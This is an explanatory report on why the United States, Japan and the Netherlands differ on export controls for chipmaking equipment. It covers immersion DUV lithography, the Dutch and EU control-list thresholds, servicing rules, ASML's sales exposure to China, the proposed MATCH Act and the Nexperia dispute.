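# Why US allies diverge on export controls for chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch position on lithography

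## The machines, the companies that make them, and how an export licence works

Chipmaking equipment turns discs of silicon into computer chips. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands build most of the advanced machines, and all three governments restrict what those companies may sell to China, but they disagree about how far the restrictions should go. They disagree most sharply over an older class of Dutch machine, which prints circuits with deep ultraviolet light shone through a film of water. Many US lawmakers want to stop China from buying new machines of this class and from having its existing ones serviced. The MATCH Act, a bill that both chambers of Congress put in their drafts of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, would press allied governments to do the same. The Dutch government refuses to let the United States make that decision. Trade minister Sjoerd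 Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten says Europe must decide its own economic future, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

### The main steps of chipmaking

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. A modern design can have up to 100, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company at the centre of the dispute. A chip factory, or fab, builds the layers one at a time on a silicon wafer, repeating much the same cycle for each.

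The cycle starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. A second machine coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine then projects light from a mask that holds the circuit pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. In the most common type of resist, the light makes the exposed areas easier to dissolve, as Li (2023) explains in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. Developing the wafer washes those areas away and leaves channels in the shape of the circuit. Reactive gases or chemical baths then etch away the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. The fab may also fire ions into the silicon to tune how well it conducts, and finally it strips off the remaining resist.

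Throughout this process, measuring machines check that each layer sits exactly over the one below and search for defects among millions of printed shapes. One misplaced edge on one line can make a whole chip fail, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

Each of these machines does a job the others cannot. A lithography machine marks a pattern in the resist, and an etching machine follows that pattern to remove material from the film underneath. A fab needs all of the machines to finish a layer, so a government can hold it back by restricting any one of them. US controls cover deposition, etching and measuring tools as well as lithography, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

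### EUV and immersion DUV

Lithography gets the most attention because it limits how small the parts of a chip can be. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the rule, which physicists call the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how much light the optics can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25. A chipmaker who wants finer features therefore needs a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a k1 closer to 0.25.

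Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that the aperture could not exceed 1 without the water. The formula then gives a resolution of about 36 nanometres when k1 is at its minimum, while ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38.

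Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The standard model has an aperture of only 0.33, but the much shorter wavelength more than compensates, and the same calculation gives about 10 nanometres. For the newest model, with an aperture of 0.55, it gives about 6 nanometres.

Inside an EUV machine, lasers strike droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Most materials, including lenses, absorb that light, so the machine guides it with very smooth mirrors in a vacuum. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. A standard one costs 170 to 200 million euros and the newest type about 350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

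The Dutch government already restricts sales of ASML's most advanced machines, so the current argument is about immersion DUV. DUV systems as a group still print most of the layers in microchips, and even a fab with EUV uses it only for the finest layers.

### How repeated patterning stretches the older machine

Engineers measure the density of a pattern by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Lines 38 nanometres wide with equal gaps have a pitch of 76 nanometres. A fab can print a smaller pitch with an immersion machine if it builds up one layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning.

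One version of multiple patterning splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Another version doubles the lines with only one exposure. The fab prints widely spaced lines, deposits a film on their side walls and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. This halves the pitch to 38 nanometres. A second round halves it again to 19, close to the practical limit of 20 given in *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026). Deposition and etching machines do much of the extra work in this version, so they matter more to a fab without EUV.

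Each pass adds time and another chance of error. Extra masks also cost money, and *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) singles out the drawback that features from different masks become harder to align as the number of masks grows. The wall method also produces only parallel lines, so more complicated patterns take further exposures. In the "7 nanometre" chip generation (a trade name, not a measurement), the most critical wiring layers took three immersion exposures or one EUV exposure, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*. Michael Lercel of ASML told the magazine that the 5-nanometre generation would probably need six to eight immersion exposures, which he thought unworkable.

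The older machine is not necessarily the more expensive choice. *Circuit-Guided Exploration* rates the relative cost of fourfold patterning as medium and that of a single EUV exposure as high. ASML, which sells both kinds of machine, argues that EUV requires fewer masks and process steps and raises the share of working chips. The cheaper option probably varies from layer to layer. For a Chinese fab that cannot buy EUV, the question is whether the immersion route works at all.

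Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The finest wiring had a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, and its shape was consistent with fourfold patterning. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) describes masks for printing wiring at similar pitches, 28 to 36 nanometres, with one EUV exposure per layer. The SMIC chip has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, an older process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that, unlike SMIC's, uses EUV.

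SMIC's process needs more masks and tighter control of alignment, and the phone chip is far less efficient than its rivals. On one test, Apple's low-power core did 20 per cent more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, against 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's machines. Ahmad and Wagner also think that SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation without EUV, though slowly and at greater expense, so Lercel's verdict seems too firm.

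Training and running large AI models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and the same chips can be used for a commercial chatbot or a military system that sorts satellite images. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a brief from a US advocacy group that backs the MATCH Act, argues that computing power makes AI more capable, that the United States and its allies lead in computing power because they have better chips and tools, and that they can keep the lead by withholding both. The argument is plausible, but it depends on several steps. The chip that was taken apart was a phone processor, and Ahmad and Wagner treat the use of the same know-how in Huawei's AI processors as a possibility.

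### The makers and their specialities

A small group of companies supplies most of the advanced tools, and few of them compete across the whole range.

| Company | Home country | Main strengths |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography: all EUV machines, and immersion and other DUV machines |
| Nikon | Japan | Lithography, including immersion DUV |
| Canon | Japan | Lithography for less demanding layers |
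| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating and developing resist, deposition, etching |
| Screen | Japan | Cleaning wafers between steps |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching, ion implantation |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching and deposition |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |
| Zeiss | Germany | Lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines |
| Trumpf | Germany | High-power lasers for ASML's EUV light source |

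The two German companies matter because ASML assembles its machines largely from parts made by other firms. Zeiss has supplied the optics for all of ASML's lithography systems since the late 1980s. The machines also use American technology, such as DUV lasers from Cymer, a US company that ASML owns.

Buyers still need these companies long after the machines are delivered. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and they need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk. US rules bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from doing this at China's advanced fabs. Dutch and Japanese rules allow more of this work, which is a continuing source of complaint in Washington.

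The effect of a ban on servicing is uncertain. Some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop running, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and could go to work for the fabs directly. Spare parts look like the harder problem, especially for lithography, where Chinese substitutes are weakest.

### How an export licence works

Most export controls on dual-use goods, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, require exporters to get permission. A government publishes a list that describes the controlled items in technical terms. A company that wants to ship one of them abroad applies to its own government for a licence and states what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose. Officials then grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. Under a policy of denial, they refuse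 every application, or every one without a strong reason in its favour.

ASML's immersion DUV machines already go through this procedure. In January 2025 the Netherlands extended its own list to certain measuring and inspection systems, and that November the European Union added some of the Dutch controls, including those on immersion DUV, to its list, which binds all members. Neither step banned exports. The Dutch government still decides on ASML's licence applications, and it is defending that power. The United States departs from the usual pattern when it claims legal authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

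Rules can sort exports in four ways:

- by item: what is the product, and does it match an entry on the list?
- by destination: which country is it going to?
- by end use: what will the buyer do with it?
- by end user: who is the buyer, and who owns it?

Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell an immersion DUV machine to a Chinese-owned factory that makes chips for car brakes. The machine is on the list, so the sale fails the item test and the company must apply for a licence. The sale also fails the destination test if the rule is a countrywide control on China, which requires a licence for any Chinese buyer. It passes the end-use test because brake chips are an ordinary civilian product, and the end-user test because neither the factory nor its owner is on any blacklist. A government that combines a countrywide control with a policy of denial would stop the sale. A government with a country-neutral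 control, which names no target, would judge the application individually and could approve it.

An immersion machine can print simple layers in one exposure or fine ones by multiple patterning, so a factory could switch from brake chips to processors after delivery, and Dutch officials would struggle to find out. This favours a rule based on the item and the country rather than on the intended use. But such a rule also stops machines that would only ever have made brake chips, and the Dutch seller loses the business whichever chips the factory would have made.

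In practice, governments mix the tests. US controls apply to particular kinds of equipment and particular buyers, including SMIC and any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. The text in the defence bill would exempt factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). If a South Korean company owned the brake-chip factory, the exemption would cover the same machine in the same Chinese town.

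## What it means for controls to be aligned

Two countries have aligned export controls when a buyer gets the same result from both. For example, a Chinese fab that cannot buy an etching machine from California cannot buy an equivalent one from Tokyo either. This is hard to arrange because an export control has several parts, and governments can match on one while differing on the rest. Matching only some parts could soon have legal consequences. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match US controls, according to Stan. A government that copied the American list word for word might still fall short.

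### The parts of a control

Controls on chipmaking equipment can differ in six ways:

- items: which machines, software and know-how are on the list?
- destinations: which countries does the licence requirement cover?
- end users: does it cover every buyer there, or only some factories?
- components: do parts for a listed machine need a licence too?
- servicing: may the maker's engineers repair and upgrade machines that the customer already owns?
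- licensing policy: how do officials decide on the applications they receive?

Two governments with identical lists of controlled equipment can still treat the same customer differently. Suppose the first requires licences only for exports to China and refuses every application, while the second requires them for all countries, checks each buyer and approves most sales. A fab in Shanghai that orders an immersion DUV machine can't get one from the first country but probably can from the second. A fab in South Korea can buy from the first country without a licence but has to wait for one from the second.

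Officials review a license application only if the machine is on the control list. Whether a lithography machine is listed depends on two numbers in the technical notes.

### The resolution formula

Control lists describe machines by what they can do and do not name brands or models. For lithography, the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) uses a measure called the minimum resolvable feature size, or MRF:

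MRF = K × wavelength / numerical aperture

This is the Rayleigh criterion, except that the regulation sets K at a fixed value, while k1 in a fab depends on how well the engineers run the process. A machine meets the resolution test if its MRF is 45 nanometres or less.

The EU list contains two lithography entries with different values of K. Entry 3B001 uses 0.35, and entry 3B501, which the EU added in November 2025, uses 0.25. For an immersion DUV machine, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, they give:

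- K = 0.35: 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 = 50.0 nanometres, so the machine is outside the limit
- K = 0.25: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres, so the machine is inside it

Both lines describe the same machine. The lower k1 value is the physical minimum, so it corresponds to the finest pattern the optics could print in one exposure. The higher value assumes a less demanding process.

The value of K in the technical note determines whether the resolution test covers immersion lithography. With K at 0.35, a 193-nanometre machine would need an aperture of 1.50 to reach the 45-nanometre limit, but ASML's immersion machines only go up to 1.35. With K at 0.25, it would need 1.07, which immersion machines can reach. Machines that don't use water have apertures of no more than 1, so the test doesn't cover them under either value.

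The Netherlands has used the lower value from the start. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) (roughly, "regulation on advanced production equipment for semiconductors") was its first national list of chipmaking tools. It appeared in the official gazette, the Staatscourant, in June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. The EU's common list had no equivalent entry for another two years. EUV machines are controlled whatever their K value, because both EU entries also cover any machine of this type with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres.

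### Overlay, and the ASML models on each side of the limit

ASML's immersion machines all have the same wavelength and maximum aperture, so the formula gives the same result for each. To separate newer models from older ones, the lists use "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. The figure is an error in nanometres, so smaller is better.

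Overlay is a sensible thing to measure if the concern is multiple patterning. The finest wiring in the SMIC chip that Ahmad and Wagner took apart had a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, so each line is about 16 nanometres wide if the lines and gaps are equal. An overlay error of 1.5 nanometres is about 9 per cent of that width, and an error of 2.4 nanometres is about 15 per cent. Both may be tolerable on one layer, but errors add up when several exposures have to fit together.

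The 2023 Dutch list covered immersion machines with a maximum overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. A year later, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added a second band, for errors above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The lists give only the numbers, but ASML (2024) named the models in each band when it announced the change.

| Maximum overlay error | ASML models | Dutch licence required since |
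|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later immersion models | 1 September 2023 |
| Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 7 September 2024 |
| Above 2.40 nm | None named | Not covered by either band |

An immersion machine in the bottom row would have the same nominal resolution as one in the top row but would align successive patterns less accurately.

Before the 2024 extension, only Washington restricted the NXT:1970i and 1980i, as Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* points out. ASML had to apply for US licences to ship them, and after the extension it applied to the Dutch government instead. ASML said the change would "harmonize the approach for issuing export licenses". It did harmonise the procedure, since one government now handles all of ASML's immersion machines. It harmonised the results only if Dutch officials decide as American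 ones would have. The ministry expected few applications, nine at first and then five a year.

In November 2025 the EU added the Dutch entry for machines at or below 1.50 nanometres to its common list, and Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed it from the national list. The entry for the NXT:1970i and 1980i remained a purely Dutch control. A dealer in another EU country who wanted to export a used NXT:1980i to China just after the change would have needed a licence only if that country's own government required one, because the common list had no entry for the machine. EU members were therefore not automatically aligned even with each other on the older models.

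### What else is on the Dutch list

Scanners, as the trade calls these lithography machines, were one of six kinds of equipment on the 2023 list. The others were:

- pellicles for EUV, which are thin membranes that keep dust off the mask
- machines for making those pellicles
- tools that deposit certain metals a layer of atoms at a time
- tools that grow crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium
- tools that fill very narrow gaps between metal lines with insulating material

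The list also covered software specially designed for the equipment, and technology necessary to develop, produce or use it.

The largest extension came into force on 1 April 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added further deposition tools, including some for molybdenum and ruthenium, and some cleaning tools. It also added several products that could help a fab get more out of scanners it already owns:

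- equipment designed or modified to make a listed immersion scanner process at least 1 per cent more wafers per hour
- inspection systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers
- some systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres
- software that optimises the patterns on masks for DUV machines

The 1 per cent limit is very low, amounting to two wafers an hour on a scanner that handles 200. But speed is valuable to a fab that relies on multiple patterning and may not be able to buy another scanner. The measuring tools matter for a similar reason. A fab that can measure its alignment errors more precisely has a better chance of correcting them, whatever alignment accuracy the scanner's maker guarantees.

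Besides the scanner entry, the EU adopted the Dutch controls on EUV pellicles and some deposition tools in November 2025. The Dutch ministry said that the EU's changes that month included only two products the Netherlands did not already control, and that it knew of no Dutch company that made or exported either. Another EU update took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), by the customs software company AEB, lists equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers among the additions. The Netherlands had controlled some tools of both kinds since April 2025, so the EU list again seems to be following the Dutch one, about a year and a half later. The same update added equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

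### American and Dutch controls compared

The main US rule on chipmaking equipment is *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in October 2023 to revise a first version from October 2022. According to *Semiconductor and advanced computing export control rules* (2023), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the new rule added types of equipment and extended the licence requirement, which already applied to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau made further changes in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also claimed authority over more goods made abroad.

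The Dutch rules are structured differently. They require a licence to export the listed equipment and do not mention China. Goods can move freely within the EU. Lester (2026) notes in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* that national lists apply to all destinations outside the EU unless an entry states otherwise.

| Part of the control | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
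| Lithography | Immersion DUV, with a separate entry for mid-range models | EUV; immersion DUV with an overlay error up to 2.40 nm |
| Other equipment | Deposition, etching and measuring tools | Deposition, etching, cleaning, inspection and measuring tools, partly through the EU list |
| Destinations | China, Macau and 21 other countries under a US arms embargo | All countries outside the EU |
| End users | Named buyers such as SMIC, and fabs that make advanced chips; mid-range immersion machines only at advanced sites | No buyers named; the exporter must identify the end user |
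| Components | Include specially designed parts for mid-range immersion machines going to advanced chip production | Specially designed components and accessories for listed equipment |
| Servicing | US toolmakers may not service machines at advanced Chinese fabs | No general ban; licences for listed parts, software and technology |
| Licensing policy | The bureau decides, and can suspend or revoke licences | The trade ministry decides case by case, and can attach conditions or revoke licences |

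Japan also requires licences for chipmaking tools, and on servicing its rules are closer to the Dutch ones than to the American ones.

On paper, the Dutch control is broader than the American one in some respects. ASML needs a Dutch licence to send an NXT:2000i to South Korea as well as to China, while the US requirement for embargoed countries does not apply to South Korea. The Dutch rule for the NXT:1980i also covers more buyers. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the October 2023 US rule restricted mid-range immersion machines only at a limited number of advanced sites. Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to supply one to an ordinary Chinese factory making chips for car brakes, which the US restriction would not have covered.

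American critics of the Dutch controls therefore object mainly to the licences the Dutch government grants and the work ASML's engineers do afterwards, rather than to a short list. Copying the US list of destinations would address neither complaint, and it would remove some Dutch licence requirements.

### The same list with different decisions

How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials apply it. Dutch officials can ask an exporter for the sales contract or a statement of what the buyer will do with the machine. The law firm Bird & Bird (2023) also lists the grounds on which the government can revoke a licence: false or incomplete information, a breach of the conditions, or considerations of national foreign and security policy. The last ground gives the government broad discretion to revoke licences.

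The Dutch government used its power to revoke licences within months of the first list taking effect. ASML had a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023. Around the end of that year the government revoked part of it, which affected a small number of customers in China. Dutch policy became much stricter for the customers who lost their machines, but comparing only the Dutch and American lists would not have revealed this, because the technical limits stayed the same.

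Refusal rates are a poor way to compare governments with similar control lists. The Dutch ministry expected 24 applications when the 2023 list took effect and about 20 a year after that. With 20 applications, a single decision moves the refusal rate by five percentage points. A partial revocation may not count as a refusal, and one licence can cover several machines. Companies may also stop applying if a government makes clear it will refuse all sales to a certain fab, so the strictest government could report the fewest refusals.

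Counting the machines that reach comparable buyers would be a better test of alignment than comparing control lists. It is also much harder for outsiders, because governments publish their lists but generally treat licence applications as confidential. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write alignment into law, since matching lists are the easiest thing to check but deliveries can continue even when the lists match.

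### Servicing and spare parts

A government can control sales and servicing separately. It could approve the sale of a new scanner but forbid the maker's engineers to maintain it, and the scanner's value would then depend on how long the buyer's local staff could keep it accurate. It could also block sales of new machines while allowing full support for old ones. A fab could not then expand in the usual way, but its existing lines would keep producing chips.

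Whether a ban on servicing or a ban on sales comes closer to a complete ban depends on the time period. Over a few months, a servicing ban could do more damage because it affects machines that are already printing chips. Over several years, a sales ban probably matters more, since a growing industry needs new capacity and local engineers have time to learn the repairs. In either case, a government that matches the United States on only one of the two leaves a large gap. The MATCH Act would cover both, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

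The Dutch list has no entry for repair work, but it covers some of what a repair needs. Replacement parts specially designed for a listed scanner require an export licence, as does software specially designed for using one. A repair manual could fall under the entry for technology if it contains information necessary for using the machine. An engineer who lives near the fab and only adjusts existing equipment may not need any listed items from the Netherlands. The government can therefore make some repairs impossible by refusing licences for parts, without banning servicing.

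Parts can also be controlled when the machine they go into is not. Usually, if a scanner is on the control list, so are the parts specially designed for it. An immersion scanner with an overlay error above 2.40 nanometres is outside both Dutch bands, and so are parts made only for that scanner. But if a manufacturer designed a part for a listed model and then also used it in an older, unlisted one, the exporter has to work out whether the part still counts as specially designed for the listed model. Officials in two countries could interpret the same wording differently. Under the stricter interpretation, a fab could legally buy the older scanner but be unable to replace a broken part without a licence.

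US rules on components also depend on what the part will be used for. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, explains that the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made lithography machines and their specially designed parts if they are meant for making advanced chips, however little American content they contain. An exception applies depending on the country they are exported from. A Dutch licence requirement for parts doesn't depend on their use, so a replacement part for an NXT:1980i would need a Dutch licence whether the fab made processors or chips for brakes.

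## Trade exposure: what each ally stands to lose

Trade exposure is what a country or company stands to lose if governments restrict trade with China. Companies may lose sales, and China may retaliate by withholding something the other country needs. Sales figures only partly support the simplest explanation for the Dutch position, which is that ASML sells so much to China that strict controls would cost the Netherlands more than most of its allies. American toolmakers depend on Chinese customers about as much as ASML does, and Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act grew during 2026 while China's share of ASML's sales was falling.

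### Four measures of exposure

Exposure has at least four measures, which can point in different directions:

- sales: how much of a company's revenue comes from customers in China?
- service income: how much does it earn from machines already installed there?
- national weight: how much does the company matter to its home economy?
- inputs: which Chinese materials or parts do the company and its country need?

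A ban on selling new machines to China reduces sales of new machines but not service income, at least until the old machines wear out. Even a toolmaker with no Chinese customers could have to stop production if it ran out of Chinese magnets.

### ASML's sales to China

In its annual accounts, ASML (2025) reported 2025 sales to China of 9.5 billion euros, or 29 per cent of its total sales of 32.7 billion. News reports often give China's share of revenue as 33 per cent, as Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* does, but that is its share of machine sales alone, according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. ASML's *Form 6-K* (2026) reports another 8.2 billion euros worldwide from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own.

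| ASML, billion euros | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sales, worldwide | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Total sales, worldwide | 27.6 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Total sales to China | 7.3 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| China's share of total sales | 26% | 36% | 29% |

The difference between the two percentages gives a rough figure for service income. A 33 per cent share of machine sales is about 8.1 billion euros. Subtracting that from the 9.5 billion ASML earns in China leaves about 1.4 billion, or 15 per cent, for service, parts and upgrades. This is close to the usual estimate of service revenue at risk, which IO+ gives as 1 to 1.5 billion dollars.

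China matters much more to ASML's older product lines than to the company as a whole. ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China, so its 8.1 billion euros of sales there must all have come from DUV machines and from measuring and inspection tools. Worldwide sales of those products were about 12.9 billion euros in 2025, so China accounted for more than 60 per cent of the total.

The accounts also imply a minimum for ASML's sales of immersion DUV machines to China. ASML's sales of all other DUV machines and measuring tools came to 2.6 billion euros. Even if all of these had gone to China, another 5.5 billion euros of Chinese purchases must have been immersion machines. That is more than half of ASML's immersion sales, or about 70 of the 131 machines at the average price of 79 million euros.

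These figures include some sales that the MATCH Act might not stop. ASML assigns each sale to the country where the customer's factory is located, so sales to a South Korean company's fab in China count as sales to China, even though the defence bill would exempt that fab.

### Why the share rose and then fell

ASML's sales to China grew by 41 per cent in 2024, the first full year of Dutch controls on immersion machines. The rise began before the restrictions tightened, according to heise online. Chinese fabs could still buy many models, and they had reason to buy early if they expected more restrictions. Years of discussion about a control can therefore increase a company's exposure before the control takes effect.

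China was valuable to ASML partly because its customers were buying more when sales elsewhere were falling. In 2024, ASML's sales to China rose by 2.9 billion euros, while its sales to the rest of the world fell by 2.2 billion euros and its sales to Taiwan nearly halved. Without the increase from China, total sales would have shrunk.

In October 2025, ASML (2025) warned that its China sales would "decline significantly" in 2026, and in January it forecast a share of about 20 per cent. Quell repeated that figure in November as a share of sales, without separating machines from service. The expected fall is from 29 per cent if the figure refers to total sales, or from 33 per cent if it refers to machines.

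ASML's sales to China may fall only slightly in euros. When ASML forecast that China would account for 20 per cent of its sales, it expected total sales of 34 to 39 billion euros, which implied 6.8 to 7.8 billion from China. By October 2026 it expected a total of 44 to 45 billion, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). If China still accounts for 20 per cent, its customers will spend 8.8 to 9 billion euros, 5 to 8 per cent less than in 2025. Most of the fall in China's share would then come from growth in sales elsewhere, driven by demand for AI chips.

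ASML has underestimated China's share of its sales before. In July 2025 it predicted around 25 per cent for that year, but the actual share was higher, according to Caixin Global (2026). China's share of machine sales also varies widely between quarters, rising from 27 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third, as The Edge Singapore reported. Politicians can therefore usually find a quarterly figure to support a claim that ASML is very exposed to China, or hardly exposed at all.

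### What ASML would lose under the MATCH Act

Estimates of the cost to ASML range from about 1 billion to 9 billion dollars because they count different things. The lowest, 1 to 1.5 billion dollars, covers only service revenue. The highest, which IO+ puts at up to 9 billion dollars, covers all of ASML's business in China. After the bill appeared in April, the investment research firm Morningstar estimated that 5 to 7 billion euros of sales were at risk, according to ABC News. That is 11 to 16 per cent of the sales ASML expects in 2026.

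ASML could lose less than the full value of the sales at risk. Morningstar thought demand was strong enough for the company to redirect most of the machines to other customers. If, for example, 6 billion euros of orders were at risk and ASML resold two-thirds of the machines at the same price, it would lose 2 billion euros, or between 4 and 5 per cent of its 2026 sales.

The 2026 results support Morningstar's view. ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028, but now says even this will not fully meet demand. Its annual sales are on course to grow by more than 11 billion euros, which is more than it sold to China in 2025.

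It's less clear that other customers want the machines China buys. ASML (2026) put its capacity for immersion machines at around 130 for 2026, with 30 per cent more planned for 2027, or about 170. If Chinese customers dropped out, the rest of the world would have to take all of these machines, and by the calculation above it took at most about 60 in 2025. Demand outside China was weak for much of that year. ASML's *Financial performance* describes DUV sales outside China as slightly lower than expected, offset by stronger sales in China. The expansion plan suggests that ASML now sees many more buyers, but they would need to keep ordering.

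Service income is harder to replace than income from new machines. ASML can send a new scanner to Taiwan instead of Shanghai, but the scanners already in Shanghai have to be serviced there. ASML could offset some of the loss by moving engineers to other sites and selling upgrades, which become more valuable everywhere when machines are scarce. A ban on maintenance would still end its Chinese service contracts, and Techzine calls the ban effectively a forced breach of contract.

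Morningstar's view therefore seems right for new machines while the AI boom lasts. In a year like 2024, when other customers cut their spending, ASML would probably find far fewer buyers for the same machines. Because a ban would outlast any one phase of the market, a government deciding whether to accept it also has to consider years of weak demand.

### The American and Japanese toolmakers

The big American toolmakers depend on China for about as large a share of their sales as ASML does. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made a little over a quarter of their revenue there in their 2023 financial years. The proportion for each rose to between 37 and 43 per cent in 2024, then fell to between 30 and 34 per cent in 2025. Tokyo Electron's share was higher, at more than 40 per cent in the year to March 2024 and around 40 per cent the year after.

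These are shares of total revenue, including service, so the comparable ASML figure is 29 per cent, not 33. On that basis, ASML depended on China slightly less in 2025 than any of the three American companies did. Sales to China boomed at all four companies in 2024, and China's share of their revenue fell the year after.

American toolmakers kept much of their Chinese business under strict rules. The US government restricted sales to advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, yet China's share of the toolmakers' sales rose over the next two years. Fabs that make simpler chips could still buy many tools. Restricting sales only to the most advanced fabs evidently costs much less than banning sales to the whole country, and this difference matters when comparing what Washington has already accepted with what it now asks of its allies.

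### ASML's weight in the Dutch economy

The companies differ more when their sales are measured against their home economies. ASML's annual sales equal about 3 per cent of Dutch gross domestic product (GDP), which is somewhat over 1 trillion euros. The three American toolmakers' combined sales, roughly 60 billion dollars, equal about 0.2 per cent of American GDP. Sales overstate what a company adds to an economy because they include the cost of parts from abroad, but a better measure would probably not close so large a gap.

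ASML has about 44,000 employees worldwide and 5,100 suppliers. Of its buildings, equipment and other long-term assets, 65 per cent by value are in the Netherlands and 25 per cent are in the United States. But customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together bought only about 530 million euros' worth of its goods and services in 2025, less than 2 per cent of its total sales.

The Dutch state has also spent money on the assumption that ASML will grow. Central and local government are working with ASML and other companies on transport around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters, at an expected cost of 2.5 billion euros over 10 to 15 years. There is also a housing fund of 245 million euros, with half due to come from central government, a quarter from local authorities and a quarter from ASML. If ASML stopped growing, the region would have less need for some of the houses and bus lanes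 the public had paid for.

ASML's importance to the Dutch economy does not make the country dependent on Chinese orders. The company's growth in 2026 comes mainly from customers elsewhere, and its suppliers benefit just as much from those orders. Losing Chinese sales would become a national problem only if it caused a large loss at ASML.

### Retaliation and the Nexperia affair

China can also hurt US allies by cutting off supplies. The best Dutch example is Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple, cheap parts such as diodes and transistors, and a modern car contains hundreds of them.

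On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, gave himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He used a 1952 law meant to protect supplies of essential goods, and said he feared the company's know-how and production capacity would leave Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company makes many of its wafers in Europe but sends most of them to China to be cut into chips and packaged, so the block stopped chips made from European wafers. Within weeks, carmakers were warning of shortages, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico.

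Exports began to resume in early November, after a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, about seven weeks after issuing it. But the company's Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, and the two sides continued to fight over who controlled it.

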